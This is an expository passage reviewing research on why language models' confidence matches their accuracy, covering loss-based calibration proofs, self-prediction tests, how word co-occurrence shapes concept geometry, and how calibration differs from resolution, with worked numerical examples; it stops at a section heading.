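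### Changing an answer one token at a time

So far, the tilt has applied to whole strings, but a language model can only adjust the probability of its next token. To make the Canberra class less likely, the invented model should clearly start with "Canberra" less often. Whether it should start with "It's" more or less often is less clear, because "It's" can lead to either city.

The right adjustment depends on how likely each token is to lead to the class. Nakkiran and colleagues define the intermediate confidence, gᵢ, as the probability that the answer will end up in the originally most likely class, given the question and the first i tokens of the answer. Before the first token this is g₀, the semantic confidence itself. They proved that the tilted model chooses its tokens as follows:

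new p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) ∝ p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) × [1 + (e^τ − 1) × gᵢ]

Here zᵢ is the next token, gᵢ is the intermediate confidence once the model has added that token, and ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be divided by their total. For the first token of the Australian answer, with e^τ = 0.643, the calculation gives:

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
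|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.34 |
| It's | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.732 | 0.39 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The same rule then reduces the probability of "Canberra" after "It's" from 0.75 to 0.66. In total, the new model names Canberra with probability 0.34 + 0.39 × 0.66, or 0.60, as intended.

Once the intermediate confidences are available, the rest takes only a few additions and multiplications. The researchers prove that a small, constant-depth circuit can compute the new probabilities for any model. The difficult part is estimating the intermediate confidences. In particular, the model must be able to predict, before it produces anything, how its own answers would divide among the classes, though it doesn't need to know which class is correct.

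The prediction has to come early because the tilt has no effect once the answer is settled. After "It's Canberra", every continuation belongs to the same class, so all the multipliers are equal and cancel. If a model reasons for 200 tokens before giving a total, it has to adjust during the reasoning, based on an estimate of how often chains that begin like this one reach each total. That is roughly as hard as solving the problem without reasoning, so the researchers expected step-by-step answers to be poorly calibrated.

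The argument is still incomplete because the circuit proof shows that a network can represent the tilted model with a small addition, not that training would find it. Many functions are easy to write down but hard to learn from examples.

### Testing whether models can predict their own answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the self-prediction condition on GSM8K, using five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, to each model and trained only those. The adapter's rank, which limits how complex a change it can make, was only 8. If an adapter this small can learn to predict the model's answers, the information it needs is probably easy to get from the model's existing activations.

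They sampled and shortened the base model's answers as in the calibration measurements, then trained the adapted model to give these short answers without writing out any reasoning first. The training target was the base model's own mixture of answers, including the wrong ones. In the earlier example, where 30 of 50 reasoning chains ended in 72, the adapted model should therefore answer 72 with probability 0.60.

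The researchers tested the adapted model on 2,000 questions held out of training. They subtracted the entropy of the base model's answers from the adapted model's loss. That entropy is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, so the difference, a KL divergence, measures how much the adapter failed to learn.

Across the 15 combinations of five models and three answer styles, a small gap went with a low calibration error, as the theory predicts. Both were large only in the runs with step-by-step reasoning and when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in sentences. Under the theory, this small model's calibration may have been unusually poor because the model was too small to predict the meaning of its sentences before finishing them.

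The test also did not require the correct answers, which is a strong point in the theory's favour. The researchers could predict which runs would be well calibrated just from how easily an adapter learned each model's answers.

However, five of the 15 results are reasoning runs, and these make up almost all of the poorly calibrated group. Reasoning makes answers longer and changes them in other ways, so something other than self-prediction could explain much of the correlation. Only the small model's sentence answers distinguish the theory from the simpler claim that reasoning harms calibration. The evidence is also narrow because all the models came from one family and the questions were arithmetic problems rather than the factual questions for which relationships among concepts would matter most.

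A stronger experiment would change how well a model can predict its own answers and check whether its calibration changes too. The LoRA test only compares models as they are. It shows that an adapter can easily learn the prediction, but not that the original model already makes or uses it.

### Why the questions must resemble the training text

In the theorem, an answer is right if it belongs to the same class as the answer that follows the question in the data. The loss and the calibration error must also be averages over the same data. But nobody pretrains a language model on GSM8K alone, so the argument needs a further assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on each set of questions. This is reasonable only if the questions and the prompt's layout both resemble something in the training text.

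A model with a low average loss could still be miscalibrated on particular subjects. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.70 on equal numbers of trivia and mathematics questions, but is right on 60% of the trivia and 80% of the mathematics. It is calibrated on the combined set, so adjusting its confidence in the same way on every question would not reduce the loss. But lowering its confidence on trivia and raising it on mathematics would reduce the loss by an average of about 0.024 nats per question. The model can achieve that reduction only if it can recognise each question's subject. The researchers show that this is the extra condition for calibration on several question sets at once, and they expect models to meet it easily because the four sets they use look so different.

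By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect calibration on a set of questions that the model can't distinguish from others. If someone selects trivia questions using information that isn't in their wording, the model can't adjust its probabilities separately for those questions.

TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, is a predicted exception. If 80% of the texts that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis repeat the misconception that it does, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.80. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test models on TruthfulQA. They say that it doesn't meet their requirement that the questions resemble the training data, so miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory.

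The loss can therefore only calibrate a model to what people write. The model's confidence matches the truth on trivia because most text about capitals and dates is accurate. This dependence on the training text also makes the theory harder to test. If a model were poorly calibrated on a new set of questions, a defender could say afterwards that the questions were too unlike the training text. A fair test would have to measure how similar the questions are to that text first, and predict the calibration from it.

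### A weaker kind of calibration from the same loss

Two months before this work appeared, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used a similar argument to derive a simpler property. They wanted to explain why base models make confident-sounding errors, so they considered all the plausible wrong responses to a prompt. If there are 364 wrong dates for a birthday, their threshold is a probability of 1/364. They then take all the responses to which the model gives more than this, and compare two totals:

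δ = |the model's total probability for these responses − their share of the training text|

If the model gives these responses a total probability of 0.80 but they make up only 0.70 of the training text, δ is 0.10. The researchers consider multiplying the probabilities of these responses by s, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. This is a tilt with s in place of e^τ. They show that δ is the size of the slope of the loss at s = 1. If δ isn't zero, some other value of s would lower the loss, so training should make δ small in any model that can approximate this rescaling.

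The grouping here depends on how probable a response is, not on what it means. Kalai and colleagues point out that the property is also weak. It involves one total at one threshold, whereas expected calibration error covers every level of confidence. A model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero without any knowledge of language, so a small δ is not evidence that a model has concepts.

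Their work is more informative about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model to give wrong answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. They prove that a base model could avoid these errors only by being badly calibrated. In their mathematical setup, each correct answer is chosen independently at random, so relationships among concepts can't help predict it. They prove that an efficient algorithm can still reach a δ of zero, with an error rate not much above the share of facts it saw once.

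A model can be well calibrated without relying on concept relationships. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its answers almost evenly over the year. Its confidence in any date is close to zero, and so is its accuracy, so it is well calibrated. The model does have to produce dates rather than, say, cities, and it needs some sign that it has no information about this person. An unfamiliar name might be enough.

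### Tests that cannot tell model text from training text

Cao and Vempala ask a broader question about the same loss. Suppose a small program reads the start of a document and then the next k tokens, and outputs 1 if it finds some feature, such as a grammatical error, and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 1 more often when a model wrote those k tokens than when they came from the original document, it can help tell the two apart. The program's advantage is the difference between the two rates, averaged over positions in the text.

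Their theorem concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a working memory. Choose a window of k tokens, a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and limits on the size and running time of the testing program, which is itself an RNN. Then minimise the next-token loss for a network of randomly chosen size and for a slightly larger one. With a probability of at least 0.9, this is enough to find a model for which no program within the limits has an advantage greater than ε. The size of the model is at most proportional to

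k² × (ℓ + k) / ε⁴

where ℓ is the maximum size of the testing program. The length of the document doesn't matter.

The proof uses the same idea as the tilting argument. If a program has an advantage of α, multiplying the probability of every continuation that it marks with a 1 by e^−α lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. A slightly larger network can include the program and make this correction itself, whatever the program tests for. So if moving to the larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k) per token, no program within the limits can have an advantage above ε. For a window of k = 10 tokens and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss can't fall by this much at many different sizes before it reaches its minimum, so a randomly chosen size will usually meet this condition.

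The program could test calibration by outputting 1 if the text before the window is a question on which the model has a confidence of 0.70 and the next k tokens give the model's most likely answer. For the overconfident model in the earlier example, it would output 1 for 70% of the model's answers to these questions but only 60% of the answers in the text. But the theorem covers this test only if a small RNN can group answers by meaning and estimate the model's confidence. This requirement is close to the self-prediction condition of Nakkiran and colleagues, although Cao and Vempala reached their result in a different way.

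The guarantee is also weak for rare kinds of text. If such questions occur at one position in 10,000, an overconfidence of 0.10 gives the program an advantage of only 0.00001. The network size in the theorem grows with 1/ε⁴, so ruling out an advantage that small could require a network far too large to build. A much smaller model might do just as well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

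The theorem's other assumptions are strong too. It applies to RNNs, while current language models are usually transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size, and leaves open how much text this would take. The resulting model's running time might also have to grow exponentially with k, which Cao and Vempala believe is unavoidable for some kinds of text. For example, a small program can check a list of prime factors by multiplying them, but finding the factors of a large number is thought to be intractable. In such a case, the model might need an impractical amount of computation to pass a test that takes little computation to run.

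### Where concepts could enter

The loss favours calibration for any grouping of answers that a model can easily predict, even if the grouping is unrelated to meaning. Semantic calibration is therefore weaker evidence for concepts than it first appears.

But the argument doesn't explain why models can easily predict which answer class their response will fall in. If a network represented the concept of Canberra before producing any wording of that answer, it could use this representation to estimate the probability of the whole class, then adjust the probabilities of both "Canberra" and "It's" to match. Without something like this, it might have to learn a separate adjustment for each phrasing.

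Surface correlations could also explain at least part of this calibration. A model might estimate its confidence from how common the country's name is. It would still need to work out which tokens lead to its most likely answer, but the first token of a one-word answer usually identifies the answer. Even in a full sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", one token usually determines the city, and the model could predict that token from the words just before it. Surface correlations explain good calibration less easily for sentences than for single words, but good calibration for sentences doesn't rule them out.

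Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers only by meaning. Researchers could sort the same sampled answers in other ways, for example by first letter or at random into classes of similar size, and repeat both the calibration measurements and the LoRA test. If semantic classes were much easier to predict than other classes of similar size and spread, concept structure would be a good candidate explanation. If semantic classes were no easier to predict, the loss would explain most of the effect without concept structure.

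## How word co-occurrence produces concept structure

A model could predict the meaning of its own answer more easily if the training text already linked words by meaning. The simplest statistic that might capture such links is co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. Co-occurrence counts ignore grammar and word order and need no human labels, but researchers have used them to reproduce categories of living things, analogies, the cycle of the months and a rough map of the United States.

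### From counts to word vectors

To count co-occurrences, a program goes through a text and pairs each word with every other word within a fixed distance, such as 16 words. It usually gives nearer pairs more weight. P_ij is the share of all these pairs that join words i and j, and P_i is the overall share of word i. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how far the text departs from this:

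PMI(i, j) = ln(P_ij / (P_i × P_j))

In an invented example, "bird" has a share of 0.001 and "nest" has a share of 0.0002. By chance, the pair would have a share of 0.0000002. If its actual share is ten times that, the PMI is ln(10), or 2.30. A pair that appears as often as expected by chance has a PMI of zero, and a rarer pair has a negative PMI. PMI divides by the words' separate frequencies because a word like "the" appears near almost everything.

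PMI has a practical drawback, which is that it falls to minus infinity for two words that never appear together. Researchers therefore often use a closely related quantity, normalized co-occurrence:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i × P_j) / (½ × (P_ij + P_i × P_j))

This measure always lies between −2 and 2. For "bird" and "nest" it is 1.64. For a pair of words that appear together only 10% more often than chance, both measures are about 0.095.

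Word2vec, a method from 2013, uses co-occurrence to give every word a vector, which is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that often appear together end up with a large inner product, which is the sum of the products of their vectors' matching numbers. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that this training is approximately the same as looking for vectors whose inner products match the table M.

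The best match comes from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector gives each word a number. If we pick a word, multiply every word's number by its co-occurrence with the chosen word, and add up the results, we get the chosen word's own number times a constant. This constant, the eigenvalue, is the same whichever word we pick. Each eigenvector supplies one dimension of the word vectors, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Word2vec with 300 dimensions approximately keeps the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so we can find out which concepts shape the vectors by checking which eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues.

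### Broad categories before fine ones

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains how co-occurrence produces concept structure for words in a hierarchy. The paper uses WordNet, a database that links each noun to a more general one, so "owl" links to "bird", "bird" to "animal", and "animal" to "organism". The distance between two words is the number of links separating them. For example, "bird" and "fish" are two links apart because both link to "animal".

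In English Wikipedia, closer words co-occurred more on average. Normalized co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance d, and the researchers fitted this curve to it:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × d)

Each extra link multiplies the value by about 0.29. For a small tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal", the curve gives:

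| Distance | Example | Normalized co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 |
| 4 | bird and flower | 0.014 |

These values are enough to calculate the eigenvectors by hand. The vector that separates birds from fish has 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for every other word. The total for "bird" is 1.967 − 0.166, or 1.801, and the total for "fish" is −1.801. Every other word is equally far from both, so its total is zero. The vector is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.801. The same calculation gives the same eigenvalue for the split between flowers and trees.

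To separate animals from plants, give "animal" 1, "bird" and "fish" 0.867 each, and the plant words the same numbers with a minus sign. "Organism" gets 0. The total for "animal" is then

1.967 + 2 × 0.867 × 0.572 − 0.166 − 2 × 0.867 × 0.048 = 2.709

The total for "bird" is 2.349, which is 2.709 × 0.867, so this is also an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 2.709. The eigenvalue is larger because birds, fish and animals all co-occur with one another, which strengthens the split between animals and plants but weakens the split between birds and fish.

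The seven eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The eigenvector for the largest gives all seven words positive numbers, so it doesn't separate any branches. The eigenvector for 1.73 mainly separates general words from specific ones.

The order of the splits doesn't depend on the exact curve. Nava and Wyart proved this for complete trees with two branches at each point. If co-occurrence is positive and always falls with distance, the main split of a larger subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main split of a smaller one, so broad distinctions come before fine ones. Nava and Wyart extended this ordering to trees with any fixed number of branches at each point. WordNet's branching is uneven, so the theorem applies to it only approximately.

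Real word pairs also scatter around the average curve. Under a standard bound that the researchers cite, this noise can't rotate an eigenvector far if it is small compared with the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. In the seven-word tree, the gap is 0.76 for the split between plants and animals but only 0.07 for the finer splits, whose nearest neighbour is the pattern with eigenvalue 1.73. Noise could therefore blur the difference between birds and fish while leaving the difference between plants and animals clear.

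The theory starts from the measured fact that people mention related things together, and does not explain why they do. The hierarchy in the text comes from the people who wrote it. The theorem shows that a method with no information about categories will recover them from the co-occurrence counts.

### The same pattern in word2vec and Gemma

To test this beyond one example, Nava and Wyart chose 11,735 nouns, each matched to one meaning and represented by a single token in Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter base model from Google. For each of 21 top words, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words. They then compared the leading eigenvectors predicted from the curve with those of the actual word vectors for each tree.

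Their score measures how much two sets of k eigenvectors overlap as a whole:

g(k) = (1/k) × the sum of the squared inner products between each predicted eigenvector and each actual one

A score of 1 means that the two sets span the same space. Unrelated sets score k/15 on average, which is 0.20 for k = 3. Comparing whole sets is fairer than comparing single eigenvectors, because when two splits have the same eigenvalue, such as birds against fish and flowers against trees, the eigenvectors can be any mixture of them.

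The researchers built word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions directly from the Wikipedia counts. On average over the sampled trees, these vectors scored well above a control that shuffled the vectors among all the words. They also scored above a stricter control that kept each tree's own 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree. With trees of seven words, 144 top words qualified, and most of them scored above the stricter control.

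Gemma's unembedding vectors showed the pattern too. A language model has one such vector for each token, whatever the context, which makes these vectors the part of the model most like word2vec. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with its current internal state. In the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was still above the controls but much weaker. The researchers used single-word prompts such as "Cat" there and didn't look for a better layer, so they may have underestimated the structure. But so far, the evidence for the hierarchy is weakest in the layers where a model works out its answer.

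### Why analogies follow from counts

Adding and subtracting word vectors can also complete analogies. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is often "queen". *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved that such relationships follow when vectors reproduce PMI, and gave explicit terms for the error. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) examined which dimensions encode the analogies.

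They assume that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, a shared attribute multiplies the ratio P_ij / (P_i × P_j) by 1 + s, and a differing attribute multiplies it by 1 − s. Suppose that s is 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. The co-occurrence of four words with "queen" is then:

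| Word | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| man | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| queen | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| woman | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 |

The PMI of "king" is 1.10 higher than that of "man", and the PMI of "queen" is 1.10 higher than that of "woman". The two differences would also match if we compared the words with any other word in the vocabulary, because taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, and the gender term cancels when we subtract. So "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman", and the analogy holds exactly. With the raw ratios, the differences are 0.8 and 1.2, so the analogy holds only approximately.

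This predicts that vectors built from logarithms of the ratios should solve more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, and Korchinski and colleagues found that they did on Wikipedia text. The test used a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats", and counted an answer as right if the correct word's vector was the nearest one. In simulations, analogies still held despite random noise and the removal of most of the vocabulary.

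Word co-occurrence counts can contain more information than which word most often appears near another. If word vectors built from these counts carried an attribute shared by capital cities, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Australia" could give "Canberra", even though "Sydney" probably appears near "Australia" more often.

### Months, years and maps

Some concepts lie along a continuum rather than being yes-or-no attributes. Karkada and colleagues studied words for such concepts, including months, years and places. They found that the co-occurrence of two months depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March co-occur about as much as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount barely changes their co-occurrence.

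An invented example with four seasons shows why symmetry leads to a circle. Suppose each season has a co-occurrence of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. If we give winter 1, summer −1 and the other two 0, then multiply by the co-occurrence table, winter becomes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, summer becomes −0.8, and spring and autumn stay at 0. This multiplies every value by 0.8, so the values form an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. Giving spring 1, autumn −1 and the other two 0 produces another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If we use the two eigenvectors as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contained only how often they appear together.

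For the 12 months, the first two dimensions each trace one wave per year, so together they form a circle. Later pairs of dimensions trace faster waves with smaller amplitudes, and the third dimension bends the circle into a saddle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. These shapes appeared in vectors built from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a later base model from Google. The years around the two world wars distorted the Wikipedia curve because so many articles discuss them.

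The slow waves explain why a simple probe can recover a date or a location. Over part of its range, a slow wave is almost a straight line, and adding faster waves corrects the remaining error. For a probe that uses r dimensions, the theory gives an upper bound on squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/r for years and 1/√r for places. The researchers tested the prediction on the years 1900 to 2020 by training probes on 60 randomly chosen years at a time, and the error on those years fell as predicted.

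For places, the researchers compared word co-occurrence for the 48 contiguous US states with a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance. The leading dimensions in both varied slowly across the map, so neighbouring states had similar values. The same was true of Gemma 2 2B once the researchers left out its first dimension, which separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Years that ended in the same digits also had similar activations in Gemma, which reads each digit as a separate token. Gemma's activations therefore contain surface features of the wording as well as geography and history. A test that measures only the concept could miss that a model's answer depends on a surface feature.

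### What survives when the direct evidence is removed

The most informative experiment deleted the evidence that seemed to produce the circle. Karkada and colleagues took a table of 25,000 words and set every entry between two months to zero, as if the months had appeared together only by chance. They then built vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their inner products closely matched the entries that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out of the calculation of the circle, because its other meaning distorts its vector.)

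The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Only 144 of the table's 625 million entries were deleted, so the leading eigenvectors barely changed. The vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, so they can't reproduce every entry of the table, including the deleted ones. Instead, they reflect the seasonal pattern across the vocabulary.

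Two smaller tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, still with no co-occurrence among the months, and the correct order of the months returned. In the second, they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", and the correct order did not return. As they added more seasonal words, the error in the circle fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words, so halving the error took four times as many words.

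Analogies are similarly robust. Korchinski and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which analogies persisted after researchers removed from the text all the word pairs that expressed the relationship, such as "king" and "queen". In their own model, analogies persist because many other words share the same attributes.

This is good evidence that text carries relationships among concepts, including some that no single sentence states. It also weakens one kind of surface explanation, since the months' positions can't depend on how often those months appear together. However, the researchers edited a table of counts and did not train a language model on text without the relevant sentences. Training one would be a harder test, because a model could also use longer patterns of words.

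### Whether concept directions come from counts or from use

Park and colleagues gave a different account of hierarchies in 2025, which Nava and Wyart describe as functional because it defines a concept direction by the effect of moving the model's internal state along it. Moving from bird to fish should change which animal the model writes about, but should not make it less likely to write about an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. Park and colleagues found approximately this pattern in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

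The seven-word tree shows that co-occurrence counts can produce nearly the same pattern. To simplify, we take the animal concept to be the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and the bird concept to be the vector for "bird". The fitted curve gives the inner products needed to calculate the angles. The bird vector minus the animal vector is at about 92.5 degrees to the animal vector, close to a right angle. If we wrongly make "plant" the parent of "bird", the corresponding angle is about 124 degrees.

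The angles are close to 90 degrees partly because of the averaging. The differences between a set of vectors and their average sum to zero, so they tend to be roughly at right angles to the average. Averaging can't fully explain the real results, though, because Nava and Wyart found that shuffling the vectors among the words moved the angles away from 90 degrees. Using a fuller version of Park and colleagues' method, they found near-right angles both in Gemma and in vectors built only from the fitted curve. The angles are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

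Several observations favour the account based on counts. The same hierarchy appears in word2vec, which can't answer questions or write sentences. Unlike the functional account, the count-based account predicts that broad splits come before fine ones. It also predicts that the angles will be close to 90 degrees but not exactly 90.

Evidence for the functional account has to come from changing the model. If steering along a direction replaces birds with fish and changes nothing else, that shows how the model uses the direction, which a table of counts can't do. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method so far covers only single-token concepts, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

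The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns where the geometry comes from and the other concerns what it does. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but is not driven by it. This is convincing for word2vec but less clear for a language model, because training keeps whatever lowers the loss. If the geometry improves next-token prediction, its usefulness is part of the reason the model has it.

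Context is a bigger problem for co-occurrence counts, because a word has one vector in word2vec but its activations in a language model change with the sentence. For example, the word "May" on its own sits out of place in the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B, but when it follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades as the model processes the text.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured such changes in 23 base models. They compared each word's activations after a neutral prompt with its activations after prompts about, for example, its category or the feelings it evokes. Each word's activations changed differently, and the most common direction of change accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec tended to change less, but the correlation was weak (−0.22 to −0.32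 in the four models for which the researchers list it). They also report that different models arrange concepts similarly, and that co-occurrence statistics can't fully explain this similarity. Co-occurrence counts therefore seem to explain a basic layer of concept structure, and the model adds a good deal to it when it reads a sentence.

### Whether text alone can carry meaning

Some researchers object in principle to deriving concepts from text. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the connection between a form and what its speaker intends to communicate.

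Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment, which Guerzhoy uses in teaching (*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, 2024). Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals and begins to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but Bender and Koller argue that it would fail if the other person asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut or a catapult.

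One objection is that the conclusion follows from the definition of understanding. As *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes, if understanding requires linking forms to intentions, then a system that deals only with forms lacks it, however well it performs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) removes the catapult from the argument. In its version, the people might never notice the octopus, but the octopus's messages would still have no meaning of their own. Better performance by language models therefore can't refute this version. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns against citing the argument as if it were a discovery about the failures of particular models.

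*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) counters that learning from language is learning about the world, because people use language to store experiences and facts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers more concrete evidence. Researchers can map word vectors from language models onto vectors from vision models and use them to retrieve the matching visual concepts. The map of US states is a similar case. Both examples show that the relationships among the words match the relationships among the things they refer to. Neither shows that a model knows what its words refer to, because researchers connect the vectors to the pictures or the atlas.

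Concept relationships may be enough for calibration. An octopus that had read many messages about capitals could say "Canberra" 70% of the time and be right on 70% of such questions without any idea what a city is. Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, concept relationships could still explain calibration, but a calibrated model might not understand its answers in their sense.

### What an ideal predictor would reveal about entailment

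In 2022, Merrill and co-authors asked whether someone could recover entailment from the probabilities of a perfect text predictor. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "There is a dog in the garden" entails "There is an animal in the garden". They assumed that people avoid redundancy. After mentioning the dog, a writer would have no reason to add that there is an animal, so entailment should affect which sentences appear together.

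Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* The test identified entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, across many models and sets of sentences, but it worked in the opposite direction from the theory. The researchers traced the reversal to the assumption about redundancy, because people repeat and spell out what they have already implied more than the theory allowed.

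The result supports the idea that models learn some relationships of meaning to predict text. It also shows that interpreting a probability requires a correct theory of how people write, because the same co-occurrence could be evidence for entailment under one account of writers and against it under another.

Entailment would also only partly determine confidence. If one sentence entails another, a consistent reader should be at least as confident in the second as in the first. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 meets this requirement, and so does a model that gives them 0.20 and 0.30. We can't tell from the entailment which model's confidence matches how often such sentences are true.

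### The missing step from geometry to confidence

The experiments on hierarchies, analogies and calendars measured shapes, overlaps and the share of analogies solved, but none measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The analogy test, for instance, takes the nearest word as its answer and gives no probability that it is right. Hu and colleagues use "calibration" to mean a statistical correction that compares similarity scores with chance.

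Models with the same concept geometry can have very different levels of confidence. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 and Sydney 0.30. Doubling the length of every unembedding vector would double all the scores, which squares the odds between the two cities and raises the probability of Canberra to 0.84. The angles between the vectors would stay the same. Nava and Wyart rescaled Gemma's vectors to a standard spread before testing them, so their test would give the same result for both models. If the original model was calibrated, the one with doubled vectors would be overconfident, but no measurement of the hierarchy could detect this.

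Something must therefore set the scale, probably the pretraining loss, which penalises the second model for its overconfidence. Concept structure could still help a model predict which answer it will give. To test that, researchers could ask models of equal accuracy questions that depend on a known structure, such as which month comes five months after November. If the models with a clearer circle of months were also better calibrated on these questions, the geometry would have some connection to confidence. So far, the evidence from co-occurrence supports the claim that text carries concept relationships, but not that they keep confidence in line with accuracy.

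## Testing whether confidence only follows frequency in the training text

A base model's confidence could match its accuracy just because the model is both more confident and more accurate about subjects that its training text mentions often. A low calibration error can't rule this out. Researchers have to compare questions whose subjects and answers are equally common in the training text and check whether the model is still more confident on the ones it gets right.

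### Three predictors with perfect calibration

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Half are about well-known subjects, and it gets 80% of these right. The other half are about obscure subjects, and it gets 20% of these right. Three predictors then estimate how likely each answer is to be right:

- The constant predictor gives every answer 50%.
- The popularity predictor gives 80% if the subject is well known and 20% if it is obscure.
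- The detailed predictor also separates easier questions from harder ones. It gives 95% to half the well-known questions and 65% to the rest, and it gives 35% to half the obscure questions and 5% to the rest. The model's accuracy in each of these four groups matches the prediction.

All three are perfectly calibrated. A predictor based on any other feature, even the number of words in the question, is also perfectly calibrated if it gives each question the model's true success rate on questions with the same value of that feature. Every question given 80% confidence then comes from a group in which the model is right 80% of the time, so the model is right on 80% of all those questions. Calibration therefore can't show which features the confidence depends on.

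The Brier score does separate the three predictors. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. On well-known questions, the popularity predictor scores

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

and it scores the same on obscure ones. The Brier score is made up of three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a × (1 − a)

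Here a is the overall accuracy, which is 0.5 in this example, so the last term is 0.25 for all three predictors. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, and it is zero for all three. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. The popularity predictor's accuracy is 0.3 away from 0.5 at both of its levels, so its resolution is 0.09.

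Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Brier score | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
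| Popularity | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Detailed | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1125 | 0.875 |

The popularity predictor achieves 80% of the detailed predictor's resolution, so even high resolution is not good evidence that confidence follows anything besides popularity. The two predictors differ more clearly when tested only on the well-known questions. The popularity predictor gives all of these questions the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.50, while the detailed predictor's is 0.73.

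### Comparing questions with equal counts

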